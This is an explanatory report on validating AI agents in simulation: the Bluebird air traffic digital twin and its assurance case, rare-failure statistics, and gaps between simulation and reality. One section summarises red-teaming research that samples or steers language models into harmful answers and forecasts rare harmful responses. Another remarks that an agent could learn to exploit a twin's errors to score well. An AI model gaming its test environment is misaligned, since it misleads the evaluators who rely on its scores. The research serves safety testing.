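Hawk's developers improved it by fixing problems the assessor had described in written comments. For instance, some aircraft left the sector at the wrong height in January, but all left at the agreed height in August. The safety comments listed one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation.

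These grades depend on human judgement, so Carvell and colleagues measured how well instructors agree. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's *W*, was 0.64, compared with 0.10 for the language-model benchmarks. They agreed as closely when scoring agents as when scoring trainees.

In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview for the trade body CANSO's magazine, Richard Cannon, who leads the project at NATS, explained one of the January failures. The developers had limited how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could keep up with the exam in real time. Cannon thought the agent's design was sound and the problem was processing power. But a controller has to work in real time, so it was fair to fail the agent as it then ran.

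Bluebird's reinforcement-learning agent has no published exam grades. The case study *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes the agent as part of simulation-based research. It also presents an imagined future scenario in which a learned agent has passed the exam and advises a controller on live traffic.

The next planned step was a live shadow trial in 2026, according to journalists Karp and Iannotta. An agent would receive the same information as the human controllers in real time and would direct simulated copies of the aircraft inside the twin. Data would only flow out of the operations room, so the agent could not affect real aircraft. The researchers would then compare the agent's performance with the controllers'.

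As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report that the trial has taken place. NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (March 2026) describes the project as continuing and does not mention a live trial. Henderson and colleagues did part of the groundwork by testing a workload forecast on a day of live-stream data from May 2025, but no agent controlled traffic in that test.

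A shadow trial would test the agent on current traffic and with real data faults, but it would still depend on the twin. If the agent turns an aircraft left and the human controller leaves it on course, the real aircraft and its simulated copy will be in different places. Radar cannot show where the real aircraft would have gone if its pilot had received the agent's instruction, so the twin has to predict it.

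### The case for trusting the twin

*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) begins a structured argument for the twin, in the same form as a safety case. Its main claim is that the twin has sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses. The paper considers its use for training and testing agents, both in real sectors and on the Basic Training course. It does not claim that the twin is safe for live operations. Live use would need stricter limits and a search for the ways the twin can fail.

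They define accuracy as how closely the twin matches recorded data, which developers can measure and set a limit for. Fidelity is how realistically the twin represents the airspace. It covers whether anything important is missing, whether each part has enough detail, and whether the behaviour is physically plausible. The twin does not yet support holding patterns, in which aircraft circle while they wait, and it treats an instruction to fly at or above a given speed as an instruction to fly at exactly that speed. It would have these gaps even if it predicted every other flight perfectly, and an accuracy test can easily miss them. For example, when Carvell and colleagues compared the twin with the college simulator, they left out aircraft that had received clearances the twin does not use.

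The argument has four parts, which Keane and colleagues call strategies:

- The cleaned data must match the real world.
- The virtual airspace must represent the cleaned data properly and replay past traffic accurately.
- The predicted flights must match the replayed ones.
- Agents must be able to exchange information with the twin reliably, and assessors must be able to judge their performance and see their plans.

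Each part relies on the one before. If a data-cleaning error gives an aircraft the wrong speed, the replay will repeat the error, and a prediction that matches the replay will also be wrong.

One of the detailed claims is that a language model, GPT-5, produces the traffic scenario the user asked for. To test this, the team requests scenarios with set numbers of aircraft, routes and crossings, and a program checks the results. In one test, the number of aircraft varies from 2 to 30 while everything else stays fixed, and the team averages the results over ten artificial sectors. The threshold is 100%, because a scenario with the wrong traffic is useless and the team has confirmed that every request has a solution. GPT-5 reached the threshold when it could retry after a program reported its errors, and came close without that help. For looser requests, such as two aircraft in line with a third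 crossing their path, the team plans to have controllers judge the results by eye.

A pass is harder to define for simulated flights. Another detailed claim is that the twin captures the variation among descending 737-800s, and its evidence includes the 15.8-point and 32-second differences. Keane and colleagues set no threshold for these differences. BADA makes only one prediction, so it cannot serve as a benchmark for a distribution, and a reasonable limit may depend on the aircraft type and the amount of data. For now, they check whether the distributions look similar and whether new versions of the model improve on old ones.

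That is a reasonable way to develop a model, but it cannot show that the model is good enough, because no result would count as a failure. One way to set a limit on error would be to find how large an error must be to change a verdict on an agent. The instructors did this for the training exercises when they chose limits unlikely to alter the conflicts.

The case also needs more evidence about agents than the exams have provided so far. Keane and colleagues want an agent to face all 12 versions of the Basic Training assessment and varied samples of real traffic from each sector, whereas Hawk and Falcon faced three exam exercises in each round.

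In January 2026 Keane and colleagues wrote that they did not yet claim to have assured the twin for its intended use. Their framework listed the evidence they still had to produce. They planned a workshop with regulators and other specialists for that March, but no completed assurance case appears to have followed by early December. NATS (2026) announced that it had also used a platform derived from Bluebird to assess trainee controllers in autumn 2025. An assurance case for testing AI agents does not automatically cover that use, because selecting people may require different accuracy and features.

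### Keeping it accurate

A digital twin can become less accurate as sector boundaries move, airlines change their procedures, and new aircraft enter service. Bluebird's developers store airspace definitions by date, so a replay of a day in 2019 uses the sectors of 2019. The aircraft model that Keane and colleagues describe is harder to keep current, because it was trained on flights between July and September 2019. Developers can recalibrate it by fitting it to newer flights, and then have to test it against flights that were not used to fit it.

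Henderson and colleagues found that local calibration can improve a method for finding pairs of aircraft that need watching. The method they used came from a sector over Brussels. On 50 traffic samples from a London sector, it scored 0.69, where 1 means perfect agreement with controllers. After two London controllers helped retune and extend it, it scored 0.84. For their forecasts, the researchers also kept separate statistics for each month of 2024, since traffic patterns change with the seasons.

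Developers need to keep comparing a twin's predictions with new data to notice when it drifts from the real system. The TEA-DT project's *Safety Argument Pattern*, a draft template for safety arguments, calls for limits on drift, automatic alerts when the twin exceeds them, and a procedure for updating the safety case. For live use, Keane and colleagues add that the twin should warn agents when traffic falls outside the conditions in which its developers have tested it. It should also raise an alarm when incoming data is too old, because an agent could otherwise act on an outdated flight plan without any sign of a problem.

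All such monitoring lags, because developers can only score a prediction after the aircraft has flown. Keane and colleagues point out that developers would need evidence to assume that the twin will be as accurate in the next ten minutes as in the last ten. The problem is worse if the twin also learns from live data, because the model being tested keeps changing. European and American aviation regulators consider such real-time learning incompatible with current certification.

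Version control makes it possible to tell which test results are still valid. The Bluebird team keeps numbered releases of the twin's software and records the other software it depends on. The case study of the learned agent calls for version control of the agent too, including a record of each trained policy and of the sectors and dates in its training data. A test result needs both version numbers because it describes one version of the agent in one version of the twin.

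Because each part of the argument relies on the one before, a change calls for new tests from that point onwards. For this twin, the rule works out roughly as follows:

| Change | Tests to repeat | Results that can stand |
|---|---|---|
| New data source or cleaning rule | Data quality, replay and prediction, then agent tests that used the data | Tests that used other data |
| New sector boundary or procedure | Airspace model, predictions and agent tests in the affected sectors | Tests in unaffected sectors |
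| Refitted model of real aircraft | Accuracy for each aircraft type and manoeuvre, then agent tests in real sectors | Basic Training exams, which use the college's aircraft model |
| New language model for writing scenarios | Scenario checks for the new model | Tests on scenarios the team has already checked |
| Retrained or revised agent | All tests of that agent | The twin's accuracy results, within the conditions tested |

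After the real airspace changes, even a careful team may have to wait to check the twin's predictions, because there is no recorded traffic to compare them with until aircraft have flown the new routes for a while.

### One case or two?

Keane and colleagues assure the twin and the agents separately, but they leave open whether that is right. Separate cases are practical because developers have tried five mature agents in the twin, based on rules, search, optimisation and machine learning, and it would be wasteful to prove the accuracy of the radar data again for each one. But Keane and colleagues warn that an agent and a twin may behave together in ways that nobody could predict by examining each alone. They also doubt that anyone can fully separate the quality of synthetic data from the agents that trained on it.

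As the last row of the table shows, the developers measured the twin's accuracy on flights directed by human controllers. This is a concern because a learned agent might issue many small turns or descend aircraft in steps that no human would choose, creating conditions in which nobody has checked the twin's predictions. The accuracy results would not cover those flights, though they would still be correct for the flights that were tested.

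Training can make this worse. If simulated aircraft descended a little more readily than real ones, an agent could learn to score well by clearing aircraft to descend at the last moment. An agent that plans with the twin's own average predictions has a similar advantage, because the same model produces both its forecasts and the traffic it controls. Random variation makes the traffic differ somewhat from the forecasts, but any systematic error in the model affects both equally, so the test will not reveal it.

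A workable compromise is to keep one case for the twin and add a smaller joint case for each agent. The joint case would show that the agent's clearances and the resulting flights stay within the conditions in which the twin has proved accurate. It would also include runs with a different aircraft model, such as BADA, to see whether the agent's performance depends on peculiarities of the twin. The developers would have to redo the joint case whenever they retrained the agent, but could keep most of the evidence about the twin.

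## How many simulated runs does it take to show that a failure is rare?

The two-aircraft controller let its aircraft get too close in one of 100 runs. Its true failure rate could be well above 1%, because an agent that fails in 4.7% of runs would still fail at most once in 100 runs about one time in 20. No simulator matches reality exactly, but even one that did would not reduce this uncertainty, because the testers would still have seen only 100 runs.

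### What a clean record shows

Suppose an agent fails in a fraction *f* of runs, and the runs are independent, meaning the result of one does not affect the others. Each run passes with probability 1 − *f*, so *n* runs all pass with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. An agent that fails on average once in 100 runs has a 37% chance of passing 100 runs in a row, so 100 clean runs are weak evidence that an agent fails less often than that.

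To set an upper limit on the failure rate, testers look for the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance. They solve (1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives:

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large *n* the limit is about 3/*n*, and reducing it tenfold takes about ten times as many clean runs. The limit is 2.95% after 100 clean runs, 0.3% after 1,000, and three in a million after a million.

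The 95% confidence means that an agent with a failure rate above the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test. This does not make it 95% probable that the agent's failure rate is below the limit, because that probability also depends on how likely such a rate was before the test.

Suppose a language model does something seriously harmful in one conversation in 10 million. A developer who simulates a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of seeing this happen. If it doesn't happen, the developer will calculate an upper limit of three failures per million conversations, which is correct but 30 times the true rate. If users then have a billion conversations a day with the model, it will fail about 100 times a day. To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure beforehand, the developer would need to simulate 30 million conversations and have a test oracle judge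 every one.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies this calculation to self-driving cars, treating each mile as one run. Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving car would have to cover 275 million miles without a death (ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸)). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

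That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If there are deaths, the testers have to estimate a rate, and the precision of the estimate depends on how many deaths they count. To get within 20% of the true rate they need (1.96/0.2)², or 96 deaths, and at the human rate those take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock made the same calculations for injuries and crashes, which are more common:

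| What the driving has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than this, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. If the car were only 5% safer than human drivers, demonstrating the improvement would take 215 billion miles.

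In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones (2025) called the estimate of 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles silly, because nothing restricts a company to 100 cars. With 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, it would take 14 years. The objection to the time is fair, but the cars would still have to drive 8.8 billion miles, and the public would share the road with 100,000 cars that nobody had yet shown to be safe. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher whom Jones was answering, accepted that the calculation is normally wrong to assume that the car and the roads don't change. Strigini still found it useful because if the evidence can't support a claim even under those ideal conditions, the claim is certainly too optimistic.

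Miles are much easier to accumulate in simulation. By 2020 Waymo, which runs robotaxis, had driven more than 20 million miles autonomously and simulated more than 10 billion, according to Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The simulated total would be enough for the first two rows of the table if it all came from one version of the software, as the calculation requires, but many versions must have shared those miles.

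### Ultra-reliable software

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before anyone tested self-driving cars. Critical equipment on airliners must usually have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Such a strict limit is reasonable for a large fleet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years.

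Testing in real time takes too long to show that a failure is extremely rare. In a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. Engineers who ran 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years, on average, for one failure.

Butler and Finelli also considered two possible ways to shorten the testing. The first is to plot how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, then extend the line. In one program, the rate fell from 0.98 failures per input after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the 23rd would take 340,000 years. The second is to run the tests faster than real time, which works for a system that makes few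 decisions. If a program receives one input a day and testing that input takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time is 1.3 years. But a flight-control computer receives at least ten inputs a second, so at a tenth of a second per input its tests would run no faster than real time.

Littlewood and Strigini derived a rule for someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another *t* hours without one is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one, and showing an even chance of a billion failure-free hours takes a billion failure-free hours of testing. They also explain that debugging gives diminishing returns because common faults show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program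 less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that cheap, fast computers had since made very long simulated tests feasible. The two-aircraft controller's training run simulated nearly six years of traffic in 60 hours. At that speed, one server would take about 400 years to simulate the three billion failure-free hours needed to support a claim of one failure per billion hours, and 5,000 servers would take about a month. A large company could afford that, at least for a simulator this simple. But an oracle that misses one kind of failure will keep missing it however long the test runs, so the doubt then shifts, as Littlewood and Strigini say, to the test equipment and the oracle.

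### What earlier evidence can add

Developers usually already have evidence from design reviews, component tests and experience with similar systems, and Bayesian statistics lets them combine it with the test results. An assessor first assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, then updates those probabilities as results come in. When failures are very rare, the results change the probabilities little, so a careless initial choice can determine the estimated failure rate.

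Zhao and colleagues use a more cautious version called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor makes only a limited statement, such as "I am 90% confident that this car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver". The calculation then uses the least favourable probability distribution that fits the statement. For a car with no deaths so far, this distribution gives a 90% probability that the car is only just 100 times safer than a human driver, and a 10% probability that it is only just worse than one.

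The odds in the car's favour therefore start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1, so they must rise by a factor of 19/9, or about 2.1. Driving *n* miles without a death multiplies the odds by roughly e^(1.08 × 10⁻⁸ × *n*), which reaches 2.1 after 69 million miles. An assessor who was only 10% confident would start at odds of 1 to 9 and need them to rise by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million lies between the two.

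This reduction in test miles is valid only if the starting confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on a simple safety system that can stop the car without using machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. Even so, 90% confidence that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver is a very strong claim to make before road testing, and it is already close to the 95% confidence that the testing is supposed to provide. Deaths during testing also increase the required mileage more under this method. If 43 deaths occurred, the assessor who started at 90% confidence would need 79 billion miles to show a death rate 20% below that of human drivers, compared with about 5 billion by Kalra and Paddock's method.

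### Sampling the dangerous cases

Most simulated miles are uneventful, so testers can save a great deal by simulating mainly the dangerous ones. To get a failure rate from such a test, they have to correct for having made danger more common than it is. Importance sampling does this by giving each run a weight:

estimated failure rate = (1/*k*) × Σ *h*(*x*ᵢ) × *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *k* is the number of runs, and *h* is 1 if the agent failed in run *x*ᵢ and 0 if it passed. *p* is the probability of such a run in real use, and *q* is its probability in the test. If the testers made a situation 100 times more common than it is in real use, each failure in it counts as a hundredth of a failure.

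Suppose another car cuts in dangerously in one of every 10,000 drives. The testers simulate 1,000 drives that all contain such a cut-in, and the agent fails in 20. Each failure has a weight of 1/10,000, so the estimate is 20/1,000 × 1/10,000, or two failures per million drives. Because of random error, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 3.1 per million. Testers who sampled ordinary drives would need about 10 million of them to see 20 such failures.

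This estimate depends on the one-in-10,000 figure. If cut-ins are twice as common, the failure rate doubles too. The simulated cut-ins also need the same mix of speeds and distances as real ones, or weights that correct for the difference. Most importantly, the figure of two per million covers only cut-ins. If the agent also fails to see pedestrians in fog, and none of the runs contained fog, the estimate leaves out those failures, however common they are. To include every kind of failure, *q* must be above zero wherever a failure is possible, and nobody can check this for dangers they haven't thought of.

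Choosing which moments to make dangerous is hard, because a crash usually takes several unlucky events in a row. In 2023 Feng and colleagues published dense reinforcement learning, a method that trains the surrounding traffic to create danger. It removes uneventful moments from the training data, so the traffic learns only from moments that affect safety. The method aims to estimate how often crashes happen, whereas adaptive stress testing looks for likely failures. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that dense reinforcement learning speeds up crash-rate estimation by 1,000 to 100,000 times.

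TeraSim is an open-source traffic simulator that uses this method. Its developers define events such as a pedestrian running across against a red light, and use crash statistics to set how often each should occur. The learned program then makes these events more frequent when the car under test is vulnerable. Sun and colleagues used TeraSim to test the planning software of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 episodes that took 936 hours of computing. Autoware crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the rate they give for an average human driver.

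That comparison is only rough. The human rate, 1.86 crashes per million miles, is close to Kalra and Paddock's figure for reported crashes, but many minor crashes go unreported, and their estimate for all crashes is twice as high. The simulated rate may also include crashes that were mainly another driver's fault. In one example from Sun and colleagues, Autoware braked to a stop after a car cut in, then pulled away so slowly that the car behind hit it. On the other hand, the test gave Autoware's planner the exact position of every object, so it left out any crashes that faulty vision would cause. None of this is likely to explain a factor of 2,000. A system that crashes every 240 miles is easy to measure, though, so a car about as safe as a human driver would be a harder test of the method.

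In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reviewed ways to reduce the road testing that driving systems need. They found that every method had substantial shortcomings and that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

### Forecasting rare answers from language models

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a harmful request 1,000 times and then comply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B, one of Meta's models, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

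Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activity in a direction that makes refusal less likely. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by the original model's probability of giving it, divided by the unsafe version's probability. To keep the two versions similar, they could blend the versions' word choices or let the original model take over after the first few words. With 500 answers, they could measure a probability of about one in 10,000. Overall, the method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

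The method requires access to the model's inner workings, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model. The program that judges the answers must also be very accurate, because wrongly flagging one safe answer in 10,000 would produce an error as large as the probability being measured. Angell and colleagues found that an innocent rewording of a request could change the risk by several orders of magnitude, so a low figure for one wording gives little assurance about another.

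Developers therefore also need to forecast the risk from requests they have not tried. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues do this by measuring the probability of a harmful answer to each test request and tracking how the highest probability grows with the number of requests. If the worst of 100 requests has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third. Their method assumes that it will shrink by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase. The worst of 10,000 requests would then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. In practice, they fit this trend to the ten riskiest requests in the test set.

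To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write many requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Forecasts for the single worst request, across test sets of different sizes, were that close in 72% of cases and too low in 34%. These forecasts are accurate enough to warn a developer of a coming problem, but too rough to certify that a model is safe. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of requests as the test contains. If they invent a new way to get round the model's safeguards, the trend no longer applies.

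### Runs that do not count separately

The 3/*n* limit assumes independent runs. Simulated runs often aren't independent, because they share a starting scenario, a map or a simulated user. Suppose a tester runs 50 scenarios 20 times each, with small random changes, and all 1,000 runs pass. If the changes never affect the result, the tester has made only 50 observations, and the limit is 5.8% instead of 0.3%.

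Failures also cluster within a run. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the example of a self-driving car that makes several mistakes in a row after driving conditions suddenly change. An error can also corrupt a program's memory and cause further errors. Salako and Zhao modelled this clustering by letting the chance of failure depend on whether the previous run failed, and found that assuming independence can make a claim too optimistic. In some cases, a record with no failures justified less confidence than a record with a few. One reason is that strongly linked runs would also produce long stretches without failures, whereas scattered failures suggest that the runs are not strongly linked.

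A simple count of failures also leaves out what kind they were. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to override a car's planned movement. In their example, the monitor makes four mistakes in 50,000 decisions: two needless interventions and two failures to intervene. They show that an assessor who knows only the total can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion, even when trying to be cautious.

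### Tuning and updates

Developers usually fix the failures they find and then run the tests again. Suppose an agent has 10,000 faults, each causing a failure in one run in a million, so the agent fails in 1% of runs. A set of 1,000 test runs will reveal about ten of the faults. The developers repair those perfectly, repeat the same tests and see no failures. The 3/*n* formula would give an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate, but 9,990 faults remain and the agent still fails in 0.999% of runs.

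Choosing between versions has a similar effect. An agent that fails in 0.3% of runs has a 5% chance of passing all of 1,000 runs. If developers train 20 such agents and keep whichever does best, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes every run by luck. They can avoid both problems by making the final count on new scenarios that nobody used for training, repair or selection. A simulator can generate these easily, but they are no longer suitable for a final count once developers tune the agent on them.

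Any later update makes it unclear how much of the old count still applies. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and they see no way to rule this out except to run the program for a long time afterwards. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much more driving an update requires for a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for the assessor who started at 90% confidence. If the assessor is 99% confident that the update makes the car no less safe, the new version needs another 19 million miles. With 80% confidence, it needs 170 million. That is more than the original car needed, because the assessor's initial 90% confidence was in the old version and applies to the new one only to the extent that the assessor believes the update made the car no less safe.

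A company can limit the harm from a wrong estimate by releasing a new version in stages. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule, 10 million miles without a failure give a 50% chance of another 10 million without one, but a 91% chance of another million. Salako and Muhammad describe a scheme by Bishop and colleagues called confidence bootstrapping. In this scheme, early deployment keeps the risk small, and each safe period supports a stronger prediction for the next.

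## When does a result in simulation hold in the real world?

The 3/*n* limit applies only to how often an agent fails inside the simulator. Even after millions of simulated runs without a failure, the agent could fail far more often on a real road. Engineers use the term "reality gap" for the difference between what happens in a simulation and what would happen in the matching real situation.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of error that the gap can cause. The first is false confidence, which occurs when an agent passes in a simulator that is easier than reality but fails in the real world. This can put an unsafe agent on the road. The second is a false alarm, a simulated failure that would not happen in reality, which wastes engineers' time. Developers can reduce false confidence by requiring a wider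 margin in simulation, such as 3 metres from a pedestrian instead of 2, but this produces more false alarms.

How much the gap between simulation and reality matters depends on what the result is for. Developers looking for faults can tolerate some false alarms, because they can investigate each one. To choose between two versions of an agent, they only need the simulator to rank the two correctly. To estimate how often the agent will fail in use, they also need to know how many real failures the simulator misses.

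### The same tests on a real car

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compared a full-size Lincoln car with its simulated counterpart. Both ran Apollo, an open-source driving system that uses neural networks to detect obstacles. The researchers built a simulated copy of a California test track and had the car turn right across the path of a pedestrian who starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. Varying the pedestrian's timing produced 1,294 simulated tests. About 2% were unsafe, meaning that the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian.

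They then repeated seven of the tests on the track, using a dummy on a moving platform. Five of the eight runs based on unsafe simulations were also unsafe on the track, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs based on safe simulations, 14 were safe. In the other, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation.

Simulation was a good way to choose track tests because it picked out cases in which the real car often failed. But 15 runs are too few to show that a simulated pass is reliable. Even if the runs were independent, one failure in 15 would be consistent with a true failure rate as high as 28%. The track also added variation. An operator had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out, and five runs of one test gave closest distances from 3.4 to 14.4 metres.

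*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) found much worse agreement between simulation and real runs of a small model car on indoor tracks. The study tested two driving systems. One detected obstacles with lidar, which measures distance with light, and used separate programs to plan and steer. The other was a single neural network that turned camera images into driving commands. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

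The researchers ran each test on the real car and in full simulation. They also tried two kinds of vehicle-in-the-loop test. In one, the real car received only simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, a program added virtual obstacles to the data from its real sensors. The table shows how many runs failed in the cases where the methods disagreed:

| Driving system and room | Real car | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
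|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar, original room | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, original room | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

Full simulation reproduced none of the seven real failures, and none of the five failures in simulation happened on the real car. For the camera system, simulation wrongly predicted failure in one room and success in the other, so developers can't correct for the gap by assuming that a simulator is always too harsh or too lenient. Mixed reality gave the right number of failures each time, though from only 16 runs. It also needs a physical car, so it can't provide millions of tests.

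### Does a more realistic simulator give better verdicts?

Most researchers respond to the gap by trying to make simulation more realistic. Lambertenghi and colleagues examined 235 studies of driving simulation in their October 2026 mapping of the field. They found that 76% tried to reduce the gap and 94% reported some form of measurement or validation. Studies can measure whether the simulated sensor data look right, whether the driving system behaves the same way, whether the vehicle moves correctly, and whether safety outcomes such as collisions match. Only 61 studies reported more than one of these, and only three reported all four.

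Improving the simulator's images affects a test result only if it changes the agent's behaviour enough to change whether the run passes. Even a large visual improvement may not change the agent's behaviour. If a car only just stops in time, a small timing error may be enough to turn a pass into a failure.

In simulation, the model car's left-turn radius was 45% too small, an error easily seen by plotting its path. Yet when the researchers gave the lidar system the true positions of the obstacles, the real and simulated cars both passed all eight runs. The real car's failures came from errors in detecting obstacles, which the simulated lidar did not reproduce. Correcting only the steering would have made the simulator more accurate, but its test result would still have been wrong.

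Lambertenghi and colleagues could not determine how many of the 235 studies had traced a discrepancy through to a changed verdict. They recommend collecting pairs of simulated and physical runs and reporting how often the verdicts disagree in each direction.

### Why real tests set the limit

Such pairs also make it possible to calculate what simulation says about the real failure rate. Suppose every real run has a matching simulated run. Each real failure then either fails in simulation too or passes there. Failures that happen in both can't be more common than simulated failures overall, so:

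real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate of real failures that the simulator misses

Ten million simulated runs without a failure limit the probability of failure in simulation to about 3 in 10 million. Estimating the probability that a case passes in simulation but fails in reality requires real tests. If developers run 3,000 paired tests and find no such case, the 3/*n* rule limits this second probability to 1 in 1,000. The two limits add up to 0.0010003, and another billion simulated runs would reduce that total by only 0.03%. Because each limit has 95% confidence, both are guaranteed to hold together with only 90% confidence. Restoring 95% raises the total to about 1.2 in 1,000.

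If the car passed all 3,000 real tests, those tests alone would support a limit of 1 in 1,000 on its failure rate, and the ten million simulated runs would not lower that limit. The simulation would still have been useful for finding faults to repair and choosing what to test on the track.

Real tests are also slow. Eight people needed half a day to set up the Lincoln tests, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes. At that pace, 3,000 runs of one pedestrian crossing would take 500 to 750 hours. Reducing the limit to one in a million would take at least 500,000 hours. The tests would also have to include situations in the same proportions as the car will meet them in use.

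There is a stronger version of the argument for developers who know what share of real failures the simulator catches. If that share is *c*, then:

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate ÷ *c*

Developers could estimate *c*, the share of real failures that the simulator reproduces, from deliberately difficult track tests, which produce failures faster than ordinary driving. If the tests produced 29 failures and the simulator reproduced all of them, developers could claim with 95% confidence that *c* is at least 90% for failures of that kind. If ten million simulated runs then produced no failures, they could put an upper bound of about 3.3 in 10 million on the real failure rate.

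The weakness is that repairing the agent changes *c*. Suppose an agent fails in one of every 1,000 real runs, the simulator catches 90% of those failures, and the developers fix everything it finds. The real failure rate falls to 1 in 10,000 and the simulated rate to zero. The simulator misses every remaining failure, so *c* is now zero too. If the developers keep using 90% for *c*, they will calculate a limit 300 times lower than the true failure rate.

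### Getting more from a few real tests

Developers can still use simulation to make a small number of real tests more informative. Lambertenghi and colleagues point to two statistical methods for this. The first, control variates, uses simulation to correct for luck in the choice of real tests. Sim2Val, a method for estimating real-world performance, takes this approach. The general formula is:

corrected estimate = *R* − *β*(*S*₁ − *S*₂)

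Here *R* is the average result of the real tests, *S*₁ is the average of the matching simulated tests, and *S*₂ is the average of a much larger set of simulated tests. The number *β* scales the correction and depends on how closely real and simulated results vary together.

Suppose a car fails 12 of 100 track tests. When the same 100 tests are run in simulation, it fails ten, all of them among the 12 it failed on the track. In 100,000 simulated tests drawn in the same way, it fails 8%, which suggests that the 100 track tests were harder than average. The best value of *β* for these results is 0.98, so the corrected estimate is 12 − 0.98 × (10 − 8), or about 10%. This estimate is roughly as precise as one from 540 track tests without simulation.

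The correction does not assume that the simulator is accurate. If simulated results were unrelated to real ones, *β* would be close to zero and the estimate would stay near 12%. But the method needs some real failures to measure that relationship. With no failures in the paired tests, it cannot improve on the limit of 1 in 1,000.

The second method, conformal prediction, uses past errors to put a margin around each simulated result. Testers run paired tests and record how much closer to the pedestrian the real car came than the simulated one. For 95% coverage with *n* pairs, they sort these errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position 0.95 × (*n* + 1), rounded up. A simulated test then passes only if the distance minus that error is still safe.

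The Lincoln results show how large the margin can be. With 23 runs, the margin equals the largest error, which was 3.91 metres (a simulated distance of 5.85 metres against a real one of 1.94). A simulated car would have to stay at least 6.4 metres from the pedestrian to count as safe, and none of the seven tests reached that distance. This is only an illustration, because the method requires past and future tests to come from the same mix of situations, and the researchers chose these seven deliberately. The 95% is also an average over many tests, so the margin may be wrong much more often in one kind of scenario. Covering 99.9% of cases would take at least 999 pairs of simulated and real runs.

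### Simulators that learn from data

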